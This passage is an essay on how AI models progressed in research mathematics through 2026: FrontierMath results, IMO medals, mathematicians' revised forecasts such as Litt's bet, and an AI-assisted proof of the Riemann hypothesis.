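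Asok also notes that the reasoning traces sometimes showed the model had reached the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem. Asok would fail such a solution in an exam for "getting the right answer for the wrong reason." Later results on Tier 4 support this point. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that when Epoch AI published the tier in July 2025, all models together had solved only three of its problems, relying on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved another by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

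The models' performance varied by field. In combinatorics, they applied standard methods well but got stuck on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when given the right first steps. In algebraic geometry, a model could respond differently depending on whether a curve was described as a set of points or by the ring of polynomial functions on it, two descriptions that mathematicians move between easily. In topology and geometry, participants saw no aptitude for geometric reasoning. The models could not draw a simple picture of a knot and manipulate it.

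An example from Epoch AI's report on Grok 4 makes the geometric weakness easier to see. A 2025 competition problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the old and new curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Models put the rotation formula into the equation and get

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0,

which they then solve. A person may notice that the parabola is symmetric about the vertical axis, so that rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Reflection leaves every point on that line where it is, so wherever the parabola crosses the line, the two curves meet. The problem then shrinks to x² + √3x − 4 = 0, and the solution is x = (√19 − √3)/2. Both methods are valid, but the first relies on calculation where the second uses the shape of the curve. With a knot there may be no convenient equation to fall back on.

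This is compatible with what Ono saw in number theory. Asok agrees that in areas with a dense literature the models could identify suitable lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one), and found this "certainly impressive". Their accounts may differ simply because they saw the model work on different kinds of problems.

Asok also suggests why participants may have been more impressed than the evidence warranted. Epoch AI had told them to write problems that even future models would find hard, so when a trace looked close to a solution, they tended to assume that the next model would succeed. Participants also passed stories of solved problems from group to group, creating what Asok calls "a kind of echo effect", so thirty people could come away amazed by a much smaller number of solutions. He's joke about intimidation also applied to mathematicians, who often believe a confident claim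 from a respected colleague without checking the details.

### Scores then and now

Epoch AI also ran a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that compared o4-mini with people under fixed conditions. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, or five, and the average team solved 19%. Together, the teams solved eight problems, or about 35%, including all five that o4-mini solved.

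The result was close to a draw, although the teams had some disadvantages. No team had experts in all four advanced fields, and people would probably have gained more from extra time than the model would have, since it took only 5 to 20 minutes per problem. But Epoch AI had picked problems to suit the participants' knowledge. On the whole of Tiers 1 to 3, the model scored 19%. The contest compared o4-mini with mixed teams of good students and young experts under a time limit, so it doesn't test Ono's claim about the best graduate students doing research.

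Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score in July 2025, solving three of the 48 private problems (6.3%), while most leading models scored zero. The low score doesn't contradict Ono's story, because Epoch AI had paid authors for problems that o4-mini failed to solve. Problems that it solved at Berkeley would not have qualified.

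| Date | Model | Record score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The second figure is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The scores are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text for reasoning from November 2025 and later revised the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. o4-mini may therefore have failed some problems in 2025 because the problem or its official answer was wrong.

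These changes cannot explain most of the rise. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own, and that he now found it hard to be surprised. Igor Pak, the judge for combinatorics at Berkeley, had thought that some FrontierMath problems might remain unsolved by AI for 50 years.

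Newer tests also require proofs, which FrontierMath did not. In October, First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, and a system built around it solved nine. The Berkeley participants had also discussed a "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians couldn't answer, and Epoch AI has since built something like it. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection that were still open in August 2026, and asked models to settle them in Lean. Astra settled two. By the end of October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

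### What Ono did next

Ono changed his mind about AI. He used to open talks by announcing that he was "NI. Naturally intelligent", according to *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia* on SwimSwam, a swimming site that covers him because he advises Olympic swimmers. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he said that before Berkeley he had been "very skeptical" that AI could be useful for mathematical research.

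By then he described the model more mildly. In 2025 he had compared LLMs with the best graduate students in the world. Now he recalled that o4-mini "might not get the right answer" to a research-level problem but that it "said the right things" and knew the right papers. He said a beginning graduate student would need three or four months, maybe a year, to reach that level of conversation. He may have been thinking of different exchanges, but his later account is closer to Asok's.

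Ono told Physics Today that he was depressed in June and July 2025, because work he had spent 30 years learning to do seemed available with "a few keystrokes". He took some comfort in the last 3 to 5% of the effort on a paper, the new argument or difficult calculation that a model can't look up. Later he decided that AI could take over routine lemmas and literature searches and leave people more time for creative work.

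In December 2025 Ono became founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a startup led by his former student Carina Hong that develops software to translate proofs into Lean and check them. Khanh Linh (2026) reports in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* that he took leave from Virginia and wrote that it was not "a goodbye to UVA". Physics Today first reported that he had no equity in the company, then corrected this to say he has shares. Investors had valued Axiom at $1.6 billion earlier in 2026, so Ono now has a much larger financial interest in AI for mathematics than he had as a consultant at Berkeley.

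He now holds the assistant view and calls today's LLMs excellent librarians that still make mistakes. He said the computer "should not be replacing us as scientists", which is at least as much a wish as a forecast.

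## Forecasts that mathematicians made and revised

In late 2024 Epoch AI asked three Fields medallists, Richard Borcherds, Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, and the olympiad expert Evan Chen whether AI could ever do mathematical research without people. All four thought it could in principle. Borcherds ruled it out for the next year, thought it almost certain within a century, and estimated "about ten years or so". He gave little weight to colleagues who said that machines would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had told him the same about chess decades earlier and the computers had kept improving.

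Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three to four years. He thought mathematicians would first need long experience of working alongside it, though a decade might be enough with investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One of his reasons was a shortage of training data. The literature on a research topic may amount to a dozen papers, and mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so the training data lacks the failed attempts that teach a graduate student to change approach. None of the four had mentioned reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had just used for o1. Epoch AI pointed out that it can teach a model to find and fix its own mistakes, which might get around the shortage.

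A few months later Buzzard told Skuse that AI tools could do undergraduate mathematics, but that this was of little use to researchers, who were already surrounded by undergraduates. He said anyone who believed the hype would expect AI to be getting PhDs in 2025 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. It describes where the zeta function equals zero, and those zeros govern how the primes are distributed. Buzzard was "slightly sceptical" that the methods would work beyond some point.

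Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa, who works in both pure mathematics and machine learning, told Skuse that machines would quite likely become able to prove most of what pure mathematicians can. She thought her colleagues were "asleep at the wheel". She gave no date, so her forecast could be confirmed but would be hard to refute.

Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal likewise said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (April 2025) that most mathematicians had "their heads buried firmly in the sand". Until recently, he had himself doubted that AI would soon matter for proving theorems. Researchers who were following AI expected to hand it tedious lemmas within a few years, but disagreed about whether it would ever prove the major conjectures. Mark Kisin of Harvard thought that in 10 to 100 years mathematicians might resemble literary critics,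 interpreting proofs that machines had written.

### Litt's bet

On 9 March 2025, Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, mocked the idea that AI would soon be better than everyone at everything. The discussion that followed on X led him to bet money against Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, the best models could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The models had to do the research without detailed mathematical guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it. Litt would judge the bet and intended to favour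 Besiroglu if the result was unclear. A single paper would not normally be enough, but Litt thought an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be.

Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. If p is the probability that Besiroglu wins, Litt's expected gain in dollars is

250(1 − p) − 750p = 250 − 1000p,

which is positive only if p is below 25%. New Scientist (2026) reported that Litt had given AI a 25% chance, but that figure is really a ceiling: he would have wanted these odds at any lower probability too. His own words, in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, were that AI was "quite unlikely" to produce such a paper on its own by 2030 and "quite likely" to be involved in one. He was betting against replacement by a certain date, and he already took assistance for granted. A month later he told Quanta Magazine that much of his own work consisted of combining known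 facts in standard ways, and so was "within reach of a machine".

Litt changed his forecast after the first round of First Proof, in February 2026. Eleven mathematicians took ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model apparently proved five and Google's six, and together they solved as many as eight at least in part. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' own tests. Litt said the models performed better than he expected, although they had also written "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The results inspired him to write an essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), in which he said, "I now expect to lose this bet." He had been moving his predicted dates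 earlier for a year, but he admitted that he had also misjudged the models that already existed. He said this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content.

Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems and more than three years before the deadline. The *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper by an AI, but he expected it to do so very soon. He told Be Giant that he had been wrong about both the speed and the form of the progress. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models were doing excellent work in only a "fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They still lacked many human skills, though their extensive knowledge often made up for this.

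### The summer and autumn of 2025

Michael Brenner had taught a graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard for more than two decades. In autumn 2023, AI solved 30 to 50% of the problems from the first three weeks. In spring 2025 it solved the hardest ones, according to Harvard's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*. This shocked Brenner, who had always set take-home exams. He replaced the traditional homework by having students invent problems that a good model could not solve, and by the end of term they had written nearly 700. His comparison is useful because the course was the same both times, but it only covers exercises with known answers.

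In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Less than two years earlier, Buzzard had thought this was at least a few years away. Daniel Selsam had thought in 2023 that a later GPT model would probably solve such problems without a proof assistant, and he was right, since the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

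Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University argued in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that comparing AI models with students was unfair because models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, producing n solutions and submitting the one they rate highest. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10% and n = 32, that is about 97%, though the model still has to recognise the correct attempt. Epoch AI noted in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that each model was allowed only one submission, but a model can still compare many drafts before submitting one, so this doesn't answer Riehl's objection. The IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they had used.

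Epoch AI was cautious for a different reason. On Chen's difficulty scale for olympiad problems, the five that the models solved rate between 5 and 25 points, and the one they failed rates 50. Google's AlphaProof had already solved a 40-point problem in 2024. The advance was in reliability, since the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap. They showed a weakness even on the easiest problem, which was about covering a triangular grid of points with lines. A person can see that for larger grids one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller copy of the same problem. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this, much as the models at Berkeley had struggled with geometry.

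Riehl and Buzzard both doubted that AI's IMO gold medal revealed much about its ability to do research. Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he could not help the research mathematicians there. Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He said it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now on the horizon.

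Even so, the medals led people to try the tools. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, when mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began experimenting with them. Ernest Ryu of UCLA paid more attention after the IMO, and in October he tried ChatGPT on a question about Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the minimum of a function. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step in the steepest downhill direction. Nesterov's method also uses earlier steps to build up speed, but it might then overshoot and circle the minimum forever. For 42 years nobody had proved that it always settles at a single point.

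ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were sometimes correct and useful. He checked each attempt, kept those steps and fed them back to the model. After about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version of the problem, and a few days later he had the full result. In 2023, Tao had described salvaging ideas from wrong answers. Ryu used the steps he salvaged to prove a theorem that he thought a top optimisation journal would publish. A few months later, Ryu took leave to work at OpenAI.

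Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two DeepMind mathematicians had meanwhile tested AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs to search for mathematical objects and improves those programs through a process modelled on evolution. In a paper released that November, they reported that it had slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fallen short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months, but the team, often working outside its own fields, got comparable results in a day or two.

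*The Social Proof*, an account of interviews with 30 mathematicians during 2025, describes how AI enthusiasts announced that a model had solved open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, including one that was older than the question. Supporters then praised the model's literature search instead, which may well have been the more useful ability for most mathematicians at the time.

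### What happened in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and suitable grids give slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements that exceed this bound. Noga Alon of Princeton called the question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that the model had found the counterexample autonomously, and that a week later people used its ideas to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem.

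On 20 November, six months after the unit distance announcement, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accepted every step.

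| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Borcherds, late 2024: AI overtakes people at research in about ten years | Undecided, but AI has solved problems that people could not |
| Tao, late 2024: no unassisted research within three to four years | A model disproved the unit distance conjecture by itself after about a year and a half |
| Buzzard, early 2025: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 is an example of hype | Proved in November 2026 |
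| Litt, March 2025: autonomous *Annals*-level papers unlikely by 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| Tao, autumn 2026: an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2050 | Proved about a month later |

Tao's first forecast may still hold if read strictly, because a researcher also has to decide what to work on, and people chose the unit distance problem. His guess of 2050 can't be defended in this way. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) dates that guess to a month before the proof. In April 2026 he had also told Quanta Magazine that AI systems were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". Mathematicians who had already raised their expectations were therefore still too cautious.

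Professional forecasters did little better. Williams reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the expected date for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July and 2035 just before the announcement. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things.

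But the proof was a collaboration. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he thought of combining two techniques from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation for the primes. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. So literally, Buzzard's 2023 guess that no machine would prove the hypothesis at the press of a button within ten years still holds. A number theorist working with a model and a proof checker is also close to what Tao meant in 2023 when he predicted a trustworthy co-author by 2026.

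Another of Tao's predictions came true within four months. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July, he warned that mathematics was very close to having a major computer-verified result that "no human can understand and explain". When Williams wrote about the Riemann proof, mathematicians expected to spend months working out its argument.

### Helping or replacing

At the same Congress, two new Fields medallists disagreed about their profession's future. Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, felt "quite confident" that AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago predicted that AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them. He expected people to supply new theories and frameworks, and AI to fill in technical details.

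Deng added that as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Mathematicians did this when computers took over long calculations, but redefining the term makes his forecast hard to test, because any task AI masters can later be called a technical detail. His disagreement with Tsimerman is about whether some part of the work will stay out of AI's reach. Several mathematicians at the Congress suggested that this part would be theory-building, the invention of new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had earlier said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research.

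Others shared Deng's view. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on conversations with more than 20 people at the Congress, many of whom seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human talent. None of the people Quanta Magazine interviewed for its April 2026 article expected AI to replace mathematicians either, but the magazine noticed that people talked differently in public and in private. At the Joint Mathematics Meetings that January, many joked nervously about becoming obsolete, but everyone who spoke on the record described AI as a helper.

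### How many mathematicians changed their minds?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a broad sample of mathematicians with the same questions about AI in both 2022 and 2025. The interviews in *The Social Proof* come closest to covering the change as it happened. Over the course of 2025, an initial reaction of "leave me alone with this AI slop and nonsense" softened into an acceptance that AI was useful for small technical lemmas, literature searches and typesetting. The interviewees ranged from PhD students to emeritus professors and worked in many fields. But there were only 30, most of those quoted by name work in France, and the questions were about daily work, not the future. Interviews like these can show how and why people changed their minds, but not what share of the profession did.

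Larger studies began only in 2026. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed more than 260 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). DeepTech reports that nearly 70% had become less willing to stay in academic mathematics and that more than three quarters felt the pace of AI was reducing their motivation. Of those who used AI in research, over half did not like using it. The responses predate the Riemann proof. The students distributed the survey by asking colleagues to forward it to their departments, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, and the survey left out senior mathematicians. The students warn against "blanket statements" about what mathematicians believe.

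Other evidence is even weaker. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, invited mathematicians to describe their views and circumstances in October but said that it would not be a rigorous survey. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts recent mathematics preprints whose authors disclose substantial use of AI. This count misses undisclosed use and does not directly measure expectations.

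Individual experience also varied a great deal after the summer of 2025. In notes dated August, Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan judged that some of his conversations with LLMs had become a net benefit to his mathematical understanding only that year, and that the effect was still relatively small (Pixton, 2026). Three months later, the mathematician Kit Yates described the Riemann proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares it to Move 37, the unexpected move with which a computer program astonished Go players in 2016.
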